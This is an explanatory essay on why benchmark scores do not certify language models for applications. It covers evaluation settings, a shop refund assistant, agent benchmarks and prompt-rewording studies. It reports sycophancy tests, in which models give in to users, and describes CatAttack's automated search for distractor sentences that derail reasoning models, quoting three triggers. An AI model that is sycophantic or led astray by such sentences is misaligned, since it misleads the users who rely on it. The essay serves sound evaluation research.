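# Why benchmark scores do not certify a language model for use inside an application

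## What a benchmark score measures, and what an application adds

A benchmark for a language model is a fixed set of test items and a procedure for giving them to the model and marking its answers. The benchmark score is the share of items the model gets right under that procedure. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and leaderboards (public tables that rank models) collect them. In *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, Wang (2026) counted 14,767 papers that introduced or updated benchmarks between January 2022 and August 2026. Of those from the first eight months of 2026, about 95% use fixed items, tasks or starting situations, and 28.2% also let the model act and respond to what happens, up from 9.5% two years earlier.

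Companies mostly use models inside composed applications, which are working systems that combine a model with prompts, retrieved documents, tools, other models, checks and users. In *Evaluating Compound AI Systems through Behaviors, Not Benchmarks*, Bhagat, Shastry and colleagues (2025) wrote tests for such systems from descriptions of how the systems should behave in particular scenarios. The systems failed these tests at twice the rate they failed datasets assembled by hand.

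### How a run produces a score

GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 hard science questions, each with four possible answers. To score a model on it, an evaluator puts each question into a prompt template, sends it to the model under certain sampling settings, extracts an answer from the response, passes that answer to a grader and averages the marks. Every evaluator uses the same questions, but almost everything else can differ.

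The template is the text around the question. *Why benchmarking is hard*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compares the templates in four software libraries that evaluators use for GPQA-Diamond. Only two of the templates ask the model to think step by step, and only two prescribe the exact form of the last line. Some templates also include worked examples, and the order of these examples can affect the score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave a small open model 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, with the same five examples in five different orders. Accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%.

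Sampling settings control how the model generates text. The best known is temperature, which sets how much chance enters into the choice of each token (a word or piece of a word). Epoch AI's four libraries have default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Evaluators cannot always choose the temperature. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) notes that several of OpenAI's reasoning models accept only a temperature of 1. Another setting caps the length of the answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, Verma measured the same model's accuracy at 0.08% with a cap of eight tokens and 93.18% with a cap of 1,024. The shorter cap cut off the output before the model reached an answer.

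Code then has to find the answer in the text. Verma applied three extraction rules to the same set of outputs. Taking the last number in each response gave a score of 90.37%, and taking the number after a special marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule that looked for phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.59%, because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

The grader decides whether an answer is correct. It can be a text-matching rule, a program, a person or a second language model, called an LLM judge. Among the benchmark papers in Wang's survey, the share using model-based scoring rose from 25.8% in early 2024 to 40.3% in early 2026. LLM judges can grade free text at scale, but their verdicts can be inconsistent. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) found that one judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at temperature 0. Grading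 by program can also fail. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a finding that an agent that does nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents.

The last step is to average the results over all n items. If the model has probability p₁ of answering item 1 correctly on a single attempt, p₂ for item 2, and so on, the score estimates (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n. Most headline scores are estimates of this average, called pass@1, which is the probability that a single attempt is correct.

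A published score on a popular test is still usually a fair measure of how a model performs on that test. Verma's most dramatic numbers come from small open models, and no careful evaluator would keep an eight-token cap. When Verma compared three sensible ways of scoring MMLU, the results agreed to within two points; a fourth, which looked for the answer letter in the wrong position, gave 21.1%. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on GPQA-Diamond with one recent model and got averages between 74% and 80%, a spread that chance could explain. It also found that most developers' reported GPQA scores align closely with its own runs. But an application has its own template, length limit and parser, and the published run used none of them.

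### A refund request, step by step

Suppose a shop runs an assistant that can issue refunds. A customer writes, "hi, ordered 2 kettles and one came cracked, can i get my money back for it". Each kettle cost $40.

The shop's program starts with a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. They set the tone, require an order number and forbid refunds above $100 without a person's approval. A search component then retrieves two passages from the shop's documents, the current returns policy and an old one that nobody deleted. The program combines all this with the customer's message and sends it to the model. The model outputs a request to look up the order, receives the record, and then outputs a refund request as short structured text. A parser, which is ordinary code, extracts the order number and the amount, and the payment system carries out the refund. Finally,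 the model writes a reply to the customer.

| Step in the assistant | What can vary | Nearest thing in a question-and-answer benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Length, rules, conflicts between rules | A line or two of template |
| Retrieved policy | Right, outdated or irrelevant passages | Nothing; the question is complete |
| Model call | Several calls, each depending on the last | One question, one answer |
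| Parser | Strict or lenient, with or without a retry | A rule that extracts a letter or number |
| Tool call | Success, refusal or a timeout | Nothing |
| Reply | The customer may object or add new facts | The run is already over |

Several things can go wrong here that have little to do with how many science questions the model can answer. The model may follow the outdated policy. It may request $80, the price of the whole order, instead of $40, and the parser will accept either amount. If the payment system times out after sending the money, a retry will send it again. Even if the shop tests its search component, model and payment system separately and finds nothing wrong, the whole process may still fail.

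A scaffold is the program that surrounds the model, gives it instructions and tools, carries out its actions and decides when to retry. Some papers call it a harness, framework or agent. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair faults in real software, Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold makes a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. A change in tool access alone can halve a score. The test machine can also affect the result, and engineers at Anthropic describe how a brief spike in memory use can kill a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

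Customers also word their requests however they like. Researchers imitate this variety with perturbations, which are deliberate changes to a prompt that leave the correct answer the same. A model whose answers change anyway shows prompt fragility. The effects of developers' own prompt changes are also hard to predict. Grynets and colleagues rewrote part of a prompt for sorting users' requests, and accuracy rose by 4.6 points on one deployment, fell by 3.4 on a second and did not change on a third.

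The published test closest to the refund assistant is *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), built by researchers at the software company Salesforce. It gave sixteen systems 555 customer-management tasks, with working tools, a simulated user and records that the tools could change. A system passes a task only if it passes every check specified for that task. LLM judges grade only the wording of replies. The most useful part is the end-state check, which examines what the system changed in the records and ignores what it said it did. In one run, an agent charged a $15.50 purchase twice. Its reply was fine, and its actions were permitted and in the correct order. The only sign of the mistake was the customer's loyalty balance, which was 310 points instead of 155. Other runs also failed despite an acceptable reply. On the 402 tasks with a check on the reply, each of four systems that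 the researchers examined closely had between 27 and 42 such runs.

Finished products also differ from the bare model in less visible ways. For *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.3 Instant the same 401 benchmark questions through OpenAI's programming interface and through the ChatGPT website. On the safety questions, with web search off, the programming interface scored slightly higher, 88.5% against 85.9%. With search on, the website scored higher, 84.4% against 80.6%. These gaps are modest and come from a single model, but turning search on changed which route scored higher, and most benchmark runs use the programming interface while most of the public uses the website.

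The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members are nine governments and the European Union, advises in *Best Practice* (2026) that a test for a customer-facing application should resemble real use in its prompts, style of interaction and task complexity.

### Three claims that a score may have to support

People who cite a score may have quite different claims in mind, and the evidence that each one needs is different.

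The most modest inference from a benchmark score is that a model that got 80% would get about 80% on other questions of the same kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes this "generalized accuracy" from accuracy on the benchmark's own questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample. For a score p on n questions, the usual standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 80% on 198 questions, that is 2.8 points, so a 95% interval extends about 5.6 points either way. The formula also assumes that the new questions come from the same population as the benchmark's, which is false if the benchmark has graduate science questions and the application handles refund requests.

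A buyer usually wants to know which of two models is better. NIST's *New Report* points out that two models may differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population of questions. The top eight systems in CRM-Agent-Bench lie within 2.88 points of one another. When Banerjee and colleagues ran the whole test three times, the leader stayed first each time, but systems with close scores swapped places. The order also depends on the kind of work. The best system on customer support, the category closest to refunds, was only twelfth overall. A buyer who read only the overall ranking would have had little reason to consider that system, although its first place in customer support rests on 125 tasks and might not hold on a fresh set.

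The shop needs to know its product's failure rate, which is the hardest thing to infer from a benchmark score. To calculate that rate, multiply each request type's share of the traffic by its chance of failure, then add the results. A benchmark has its own mix of request types. In CRM-Agent-Bench, the sixteen systems averaged 90.24% on onboarding tasks and 56.35% on customer support, so two companies using the same model could see very different results if one handles mostly onboarding and the other mostly support.

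An average score also doesn't show whether a model keeps failing on the same items or could fail on any of them. Two models can both score 80% when one always solves the same four-fifths of the items and the other has an 80% chance on every item. If each must succeed three times in a row, a measure called pass^3 (in general pass^k, the probability that all k attempts are correct), the first model still scores 80%, but the second scores 0.8³, or 51.2%. The best system in CRM-Agent-Bench averaged 85.53% and succeeded in all three runs on 78.20% of tasks. If its failures had been spread evenly across tasks, the second figure would have been about 63%, so many of its failures recur on the same tasks. A business that can identify those tasks can send them to a person. Researchers at Princeton University, drawing on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, have urged NIST to treat reliability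 as an objective in its own right, because accuracy is "necessary but insufficient".

### Why teams use scores anyway

Benchmark scores take few resources to produce and allow models to be compared on the same scale. NIST acknowledges in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective, but considers them particularly useful when time, expertise or resources are short, as they are for most teams.

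Higher scores also tend to go with better models, so a team that ignored scores altogether would lose useful information. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) compares 96 model configurations from one leaderboard on twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work or multi-step tool use. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79, so a model that does well on exams probably does well on simulated office work. Part of this correlation arises because newer models are better at everything, and a pattern across several generations of models is weak evidence about two current ones that score three points apart.

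It is less clear how much teams rely on benchmark scores. Grynets and colleagues write that most teams choose models by reading leaderboards and trusting vendors, but they offer no survey to support this. For *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 City of Amsterdam employees and heard that raw scores were hard to connect to any particular use, but that seeing them would still incline people to take the highest-scoring model. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, who distrusted leaderboards but still used them as rough aids. Seven of the eight relied mainly on recommendations from peers.

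A leaderboard is a reasonable place to start a shortlist, but a team deciding whether its refund assistant may handle real money needs to know how much more it can infer from the score. Eight cases help answer that, ordered by how much surrounds the model. The first rewords a single exam question, the second adds an irrelevant sentence, and the third repeats and combines easy questions. The fourth gives the model a scaffold and tools, and the fifth adds teammates. The last three cover whole systems: business applications, legal research tools, and medical chatbots used by the public.

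## Exam questions reworded without changing their meaning

An exam question can be written in many ways without changing its answer. A model that knows the answer should give it for every version, just as the shop's assistant should still refund a customer who misspells "kettle". Since 2023, researchers have found large differences in score between equivalent versions of the same tests. They disagree about whether the differences come from the models or from the grading.

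### Earlier studies

Melanie Sclar and colleagues showed in 2023 that formatting alone can change a score. According to *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026), they found that changing details such as capital letters, spaces and the labels on answer options shifted accuracy significantly in large models as well as small ones. In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues studied the wording of instructions, using 20 models and 39 tasks. For 25 of the tasks, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo write around 200 paraphrases each and checked the paraphrases by hand. Performance differed significantly between paraphrases on 21 of those 25 tasks. Of four OpenAI models compared, one came first under one wording and last under another with the same meaning.

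In *DOVE*, Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025) varied five features of the prompt at once, producing more than 6,500 versions of each multiple-choice question. They published 250 million answers from small models whose weights anyone can download. One of these models, OLMo, scored from 1% to 99%, depending on the version, on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text. Some versions always listed the correct answer first, so a model that tended to choose the first option would do very well on them. This may account for part of the range.

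### Brittlebench

Most of these results come from small open models, so they don't show whether better models still have the problem. To find out, *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families. Most of the researchers work at Meta, which develops Llama, and the latest version of their paper dates from October 2026.

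The study applied fifteen perturbations to eight existing benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice tests: MMLU, GPQA, ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA and LogiQA. The other two are HumanEval (writing computer code) and GSM8K (solving school mathematics problems). The published results for the two commercial models cover only the multiple-choice tests.

A word-level change might turn "Which planet is closest to the Sun?" into "Whcih plnaet is closest to the Snu?", drop the small words, split or merge words, or insert extra spaces. Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the unchanged question. A third kind of change adds text to the prompt, such as a persona for the model, an emotional phrase or an explanatory restatement. In the last kind, GPT-4o paraphrases the question, changing its vocabulary, its sentence structure or both.

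On the original questions, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 78.6% across the six multiple-choice tests and GPT-5 averaged 74.0%. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost when the questions were reworded, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Kind of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Six open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.1 to 9.4 |
| Padding | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 to 21.6 |
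| Added text | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 to 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0 to 1.2 |

Each figure in the table is the drop from the most damaging change in its group, not a typical drop. For Claude Opus 4.5, the worst word-level change was inserting extra spaces. Typos lowered its score by 4.3 points and split words by 1.9. The average drop across all six word-level changes was 3.2 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.5 for GPT-5. Padding with spaces or line breaks raised Claude's score by a point or more.

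The typos are also more frequent than in most customers' messages, since each word has a 50% chance of getting one at the default setting. But real messages often have several faults at once. When Romanou and colleagues applied two perturbations in a row to MMLU questions, some pairs cut the accuracy of one open model, Qwen3-8B, by up to about 45 points, far more than either change did alone.

Altering a question is a fair test only if the correct answer stays the same. The researchers checked this for the four changes most likely to break a question: typos, deleted small words, merged words and split words. GPT-5, with medium reasoning, compared 2,400 altered questions with their originals and found five that had lost crucial information. Three experts labelled a smaller sample by hand, and their judgments matched GPT-5's in 94% of cases. In the bad cases, the change had damaged a phrase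 such as "greater than", or an "of" or "to" that linked two quantities. Five in 2,400 is far too few to explain score drops of several points. However, the check did not measure how hard the altered questions were to read, and people also slow down when every second word has a typo.

GPT-5's figures are harder to interpret. Its score fell by 3.7 points when the only change was extra space around punctuation marks. The same change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 0.2 points and no open model's by more than 1.1. Personas, emotional phrases and all three kinds of paraphrase each lowered GPT-5's score by 4.0 to 5.7 points. Because such different changes had similar effects, the cause may be something they share rather than the wording of any one of them. The losses also varied a lot between benchmarks, and resampling the six tests gave a 95% interval of 0.7 to 12.4 points for the paraphrase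 figure.

### Changes in ranking

Romanou and colleagues report that a single perturbation changed the ranking of models in 63% of cases. This figure covers only the six open models, two of which started less than two points apart, and it counts any change in order, even a swap between neighbours. The effect varied by perturbation, with a rank correlation with the original order (1 means the same order, 0 no relation) of 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks.

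Worked examples in the prompt made rankings steadier, raising the correlation for typos from 0.82 to 0.95. Habba and colleagues had also found that five worked examples narrowed the spread of scores, though it stayed wide. But examples do not help every model. Quotation marks lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 16.5 points without examples and by 27.3 points with them.

When Kostić and colleagues replaced words in MMLU with synonyms, the accuracy of 23 models fell by 7.7 points on average, but their ranking barely changed (a correlation of 0.98). Changing the sentence structure lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. The ranking was less stable on a reading test and on a set of clinical questions.

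The synonym substitutions probably did more than reword the questions, which may explain why they lowered scores by 7.7 points when paraphrasing had only a small effect in Brittlebench. In one example from the synonym paper, the answer "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Abraham Maslow's theory, becomes "Ladder of necessities". A student who had learned the theory might miss that too. Replacing technical terms can lower a model's score more if the model knows more of them, and the larger models did lose more points on MMLU.

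### How much of the variation comes from wording

To separate questions that a model always fails from those that it fails only under some wordings, Romanou and colleagues use variance decomposition, which splits the spread in results into parts with different causes. Let Y be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Let D stand for the item and P for the version of the prompt. Then

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

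The first term measures how much items differ in their average results across all versions of the prompt. It is large when some items are reliably easy and others reliably hard. The second term measures how much each item's results vary between versions, averaged over the items. The brittleness score is the second term divided by the total.

Suppose a test has two items, and a model gets the first right under every version and the second under half of them. Its accuracy is 0.75, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The item averages are 1 and 0.5, each 0.25 from the mean, so the item term is 0.25² = 0.0625. The variance across versions is 0 for the first item and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the second, so the prompt term is their average, 0.125. The two terms add up to 0.1875, and the brittleness score is 0.125/0.1875, or two thirds.

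By this measure, wording accounts for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. But the total variance may be small. A model that always gets 99 out of 100 questions right, and gets the last one right in half of its versions, has an accuracy of 99.5% and a brittleness score of about 50%. The score also depends on the choice of perturbations, since harsher ones raise it. It is therefore more useful for comparing models on the same set of perturbations than for describing any single model.

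Chance inflates the score too. Romanou and colleagues ran each version of each question once, so if a model guesses right on one version and wrong on another, the formula counts the difference as an effect of wording. On a four-option question, pure guessing gives a within-item variance of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, even if wording has no effect. The researchers set Claude Opus 4.5's temperature to zero, which reduces the role of chance, and they describe the prompt term as an upper bound.

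*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) shows how much chance can affect a model's answers. Mehta gave four open models exactly the same prompts five times each, and in 42% of cases the five runs produced at least two different answers.

Another limit is that GPT-5 was run with minimal reasoning. Romanou and colleagues note that many evaluators run it this way to save computing, but a model that reasons at length before it answers may have steadier scores. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test under three prompts. One simply asked for the answer, one gave the model an expert persona and prescribed a method, and one demanded a single letter. With reasoning on, GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%. A score that high leaves little room for change, but the scores of two small models, which were around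 60%, also changed by no more than 1.5 points.

Reasoning seems to help less with typos, which Ku did not test. When Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, the average drop from typos, deleted words and extra spaces shrank only from 2.8 points to 2.4. GPT-5 also rated the quality of the written reasoning lower when the question had such faults. Both commercial models in Brittlebench now have successors.

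### Is the fault in the models or in the grading?

If a model writes "the second one" and the grader is set to accept "B", a correct answer is marked wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported fragility comes from such grading. They ran seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each. Where possible, they graded the results with both a traditional rule and an LLM judge. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and checked whether the response matched the answer.

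The traditional rule for the multiple-choice tests was log-likelihood scoring, which was used only on the four open models. The evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to each option as the next piece of text and counts the most probable option as the model's choice, without reading a written answer. Some templates ask for a reply such as "I have chosen option B", and others number the options instead of lettering them, so the probability of an option on its own may have little to do with what the model would have written.

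On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science test, scores varied far more across templates with one grader than with the other. The accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across the twelve templates with log-likelihood scoring, but only half a point with the LLM judge. The average rank correlation between templates, for the same four open models, rose from 0.30 with log-likelihood scoring to 0.92 with the judge. Hua and colleagues found the same pattern in older models such as Llama 2, whose standard deviation fell from 14 points to 1.8, so the smaller variation was not just a result of newer models being less sensitive to the template.

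Some instability remained even with the judge. On GPQA-Diamond, the rank correlation for the four open models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the judge was unnecessary because a rule-based grader that recognised equivalent expressions gave the same correlation of 0.96.

Three students also graded a sample of answers by hand, and their verdicts give some support to the view that a question's wording affects whether a model answers it correctly. Of 300 questions, 73% got the same verdict under all twelve templates. On the other 27%, the students, who could see what the model meant, judged it right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA-Diamond, only 52% of questions got the same verdict under every template. Random sampling is unlikely to have caused the differences, because the models always chose the most probable token.

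An average score can hide these reversals. If a new template turns one right answer wrong and one wrong answer right, the score stays the same. The average is good enough for a leaderboard, but a customer asks a question in only one wording, and that wording may be one the model gets wrong.

Brittlebench and *Flaw or Artifact?* conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they mostly changed different things. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua and colleagues varied the instruction, the labels on the options and the way of asking for an answer, but left the questions clean. The most similar change in Brittlebench was paraphrase, which lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by at most 0.4 points and the open models' scores by at most 1.2. Most of the lost points in Brittlebench came from typos, extra spaces and padding, none of which Hua and colleagues tried. Two Brittlebench results do fit poorly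 with theirs: GPT-5 lost 5.7 points under paraphrase, and the smallest Llama model lost 14.8 points when the prompt included a persona.

Grading may still explain part of the drop in scores in Brittlebench. Romanou and colleagues told each model to put its letter inside an answer tag and graded only what was inside, so a correct letter without the tag earned nothing. Their separate analysis of step-by-step reasoning left out questions where they could not extract an answer. In that analysis, typos, deleted words and extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 2.8 points when it answered without such reasoning, compared with 5.1 in the main results. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the separate analysis pools all the questions, which gives large benchmarks more weight. They suggest that unreadable answers caused some of the drop, but that a good part of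 it remains without them.

Grading may also have affected the earlier studies. Mizrahi and colleagues accepted only exact matches on many of their tasks, so some of the differences in score will have come from how the models phrased their answers. Habba and colleagues graded more leniently, matching each output to the answer option closest in meaning, and still found wide spreads in small models' scores.

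Rewording can also change the verdicts of LLM judges, because they too work from a prompt. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five judge models five equivalent versions of their grading instructions. Repeated verdicts under the same instructions had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Across the reworded instructions, the average fell to 0.40, compared with 0.80 for human graders who worked from the same rewordings.

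Many of these judges had to rate something vague, such as how interesting a reply was, or choose a mark out of five or ten. Hua and colleagues' judge only had to compare a response with a known answer, and it agreed closely with the students, so its verdicts are more trustworthy than the average of 0.40 suggests. But a company that wants to grade free-form replies to customers often has no known answer to compare them with.

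### When the parser is the grader

An application's parser acts as a rigid grader. Suppose the refund assistant outputs the right order number and amount but puts a friendly sentence in front of them. A lenient judge would accept this output, and an evaluator who wanted to know whether the model understood the request would be right to use one. But a strict parser would reject it, and the customer would not get the refund.

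Mehta put questions from seven tests into five prompt formats. One format asked for a JSON object, a structured form that programs use to exchange data, and forbade any extra markup. But Phi-4, a Microsoft model, opened 85% of its replies with the marks that start a code block in a chat window. The parser could read only 2.8% of Phi-4's replies, and the model's accuracy in this format was 0.7%. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B, the largest of the four models, differed by an average of only 2.4 points between its best and worst formats. Mehta cut off every reply after 24 tokens, which probably caused some failures that a normal limit would have avoided.

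Such failures occur much more often with some models than with others. According to *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a rule for extracting answers failed on 47.4% of replies from a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but on only 1.3% of replies from Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters. Recent large models still sometimes fail to format their answers as requested. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-122B-A10B usually gave its direct answers without the box that the prompt asked for. In one condition, 20% of replies from a DeepSeek V4.1 model contained an empty box.

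A malformed reply often has the right content. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers deliberately damaged models and examined the new errors in function calling, the structured output that tells a program which action to take. Format failures made up 68.4% of these errors, and 77.4% of the format failures contained the right function and details. The proportions may differ in an undamaged model given a badly written prompt, but the refund assistant could fail in the same way.

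Format failures are easier to handle than wrong replies. The parser rejects a malformed request at once, so the program can ask the model again. Mehta also points to the structured-output modes that some providers offer, which force a reply into the required form. Neither measure catches a well-formed request for $80 instead of $40. A team that tests reworded prompts should therefore count unreadable replies and wrong replies separately, because a single accuracy figure combines the two and the team can fix only the unreadable ones in code.

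On HumanEval, word-level changes cut the score of Qwen3-32B from 37.2% to 0.9%, because the model copied the broken spelling into its code. One program had sound logic but would not run because it contained the line "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)". Romanou and colleagues did not include this benchmark when they checked whether the changes preserved meaning, and a programmer would seldom write a prompt with its words split like this. But the same copying could cause trouble in an ordinary application. If a customer types a stray space in an order number and the assistant copies it into the lookup, the search may find nothing.

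Which study is more relevant also depends on who writes each part of the prompt. Developers write the template, and Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that they compare models using the instruction that works best for each model, because they can choose it in advance. Hua and colleagues' results imply that, on average, many sensible templates will do about equally well. Brittlebench is more relevant to the customer's message, which the developer cannot choose, even if the benchmark's typos are exaggerated.

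### Rewording alignment tests

Alignment tests measure how a model behaves, such as whether it is honest or sycophantic (telling users what they want to hear). Many of these tests have no correct answer to compare with. The result is usually a rate, like the share of conversations in which the model gives in to the user. If that rate depends heavily on one sentence in the prompt, the test may be measuring the effect of that sentence more than the model itself.

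*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) describes a sycophancy test for models that handle images as well as text. The researchers put several kinds of pressure on the models, such as an appeal to authority, and later wrote three more versions of each and repeated part of the test. On a log-odds scale, the effects varied 2.1 times as much between kinds of pressure as between versions of the same kind. This was enough to identify the two strongest kinds, but not to rank all the weaker ones.

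Other checks have found that rewording has little effect. In *SyPS* (2026), asking for an independent opinion reduced sycophancy, and so did two rewordings of that request. The rewordings' average effect was nearly the same as the original's on one dataset (0.18 against 0.20) and about two thirds as large on another. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports a larger check of a different behaviour. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 test questions, and two other models checked the rewrites and removed those that failed. Four models then answered the remaining 262 questions four times each, and none showed a statistically reliable shift.

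These checks reworded the prompts but kept their tone and purpose. In mid-2026 a small team tested 14 models on honesty, persuasion and sycophancy with a much wider range of 26 variations, from typos and formatting to changes of tone and framing. Most variations had no consistent effect across models and tests. More capable models were not clearly steadier, and deep changes did not clearly affect scores more than superficial ones. In the sycophancy test, rewording changed nearly every model's score more than repeating the test unchanged did, but the direction of the change differed from model to model.

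The one consistent exception was hypothetical framing, which made models more sycophantic. The effect was larger in less capable models, though a few weak Llama models account for much of that trend. The team had only five days and used two or three starting prompts per test, so some of the effects may be specific to those scenarios. Hypothetical framing is also a questionable example of a perturbation, because a model might reasonably answer a question about an imagined case differently from one about a real case.

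## An irrelevant sentence added to the prompt

Brittlebench mostly altered the question. Other researchers leave the question alone and add a distractor, which is text irrelevant to the task. For example, the customer with the cracked kettle might mention that the kettles were a wedding present, or the shop's search component might return a passage about gift cards, neither of which changes what the shop owes.

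### CatAttack

The best-known experiment of this kind is CatAttack, an automated search for sentences that make a model fail at mathematics whatever the problem is. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) targeted DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out long working before it answers. Because R1 is slow and expensive to run, they searched on a cheaper model from the same developer, DeepSeek V3. GPT-4o added words before or after a problem, V3 attempted the altered problem, and a judge model compared V3's answer with the correct one. If V3 answered correctly, GPT-4o revised the addition and tried again, up to 20 times. V3 got 382 of the 2,000 original problems wrong before anything was added. The search found a successful addition for 574 of the other 1,618, or 35%.

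The researchers then gave those 574 altered problems to R1, which got about 114 of them wrong. An addition can change the problem itself, so people checked the failures by hand. Only 60% of the altered problems still had their original meaning, and in about 80% of those, R1's answer differed from the checkers' own solution. That leaves roughly 55 genuine failures. From these, the team picked out three sentences that would fit any problem:

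- "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments."
- "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives."
- "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

The final test added the sentences to 225 problems from NuminaMath, a collection ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, the threefold increase that made the study famous. That is about ten wrong answers instead of three or four. For a smaller Qwen model trained on R1's outputs, the rate rose to 8.0%, or 2.83 times its usual level.

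### Three chances to fail

The 4.5% counts a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, so R1 had three chances to fail on each problem. Rajeev and colleagues calculated the 1.5% from ten runs of each unchanged problem. If that figure is the average error rate of a single run, the comparison is unfair, because even a model that ignored the sentences completely would tend to look worse with three attempts than with one. If R1's errors fell at random, its chance of at least one error in three attempts would be

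1 − (1 − 0.015)³ ≈ 4.4%

For the smaller model, the same calculation gives 8.2%, slightly more than the 8.0% the model actually scored. Models tend to fail on the same hard problems, so their errors aren't entirely random, and the right figures for comparison are probably lower than the calculated ones. But the threefold increase is not enough on its own to show that the sentences did any harm.

The results for each sentence are better evidence because they don't pool several attempts. The table shows the error rate each model reached, as a multiple of its usual rate.

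| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | Smaller Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on saving | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| Fact about cats | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| "Around 175?" | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

The paper's table labels the sentences only as triggers 1, 2 and 3, so the rows here follow the order in which the paper lists them elsewhere. If that table uses the same order, the fact about cats had no effect on R1, although according to the abstract it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The table may use a different order, since the text describes the question about 175 as the most effective trigger for all models, which fits R1's results but not the Qwen model's. Under any numbering, none of the sentences more than doubled either model's errors.

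The question about 175 may also not be irrelevant, because it suggests an answer. In one geometry problem, R1 normally answered 61. With the question added, it ran into a contradiction, noted that the problem suggested a value around 175, and answered 175. A person who trusted whoever set the problem might do something similar.

R1 used 2,346 tokens on the original version of that problem and 16,420 on the altered one. Longer answers were more common than wrong ones. Across the test, 28.0% of R1's answers grew to more than one and a half times their original length and 16.2% to more than twice. For OpenAI's o1, the figures were 26.4% and 9.9%. Developers usually pay for each token, so an answer twice as long costs about twice as much, and the customer waits longer for it. An accuracy score doesn't measure the added expense or delay. But answer length also varies when a model repeats an unchanged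 problem, and the study gives no comparable figures for that variation.

The team later extended the study to more models and 1,000 problems from GSM8K. Some models became up to 700% more likely to answer wrongly, according to *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?* by Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for AI developers. The article doesn't give the error rates, and on easy school problems a large percentage increase can still mean few errors. Telling the models to ignore unrelated statements reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them. Extra training helped some models, but not against new irrelevant sentences.

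### Stable averages, unstable answers

The models in CatAttack are long out of date. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested eight later models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They placed about 10,000 tokens of invented words in front of questions from MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions). Each model answered every question 20 times without the invented words and 20 times with them.

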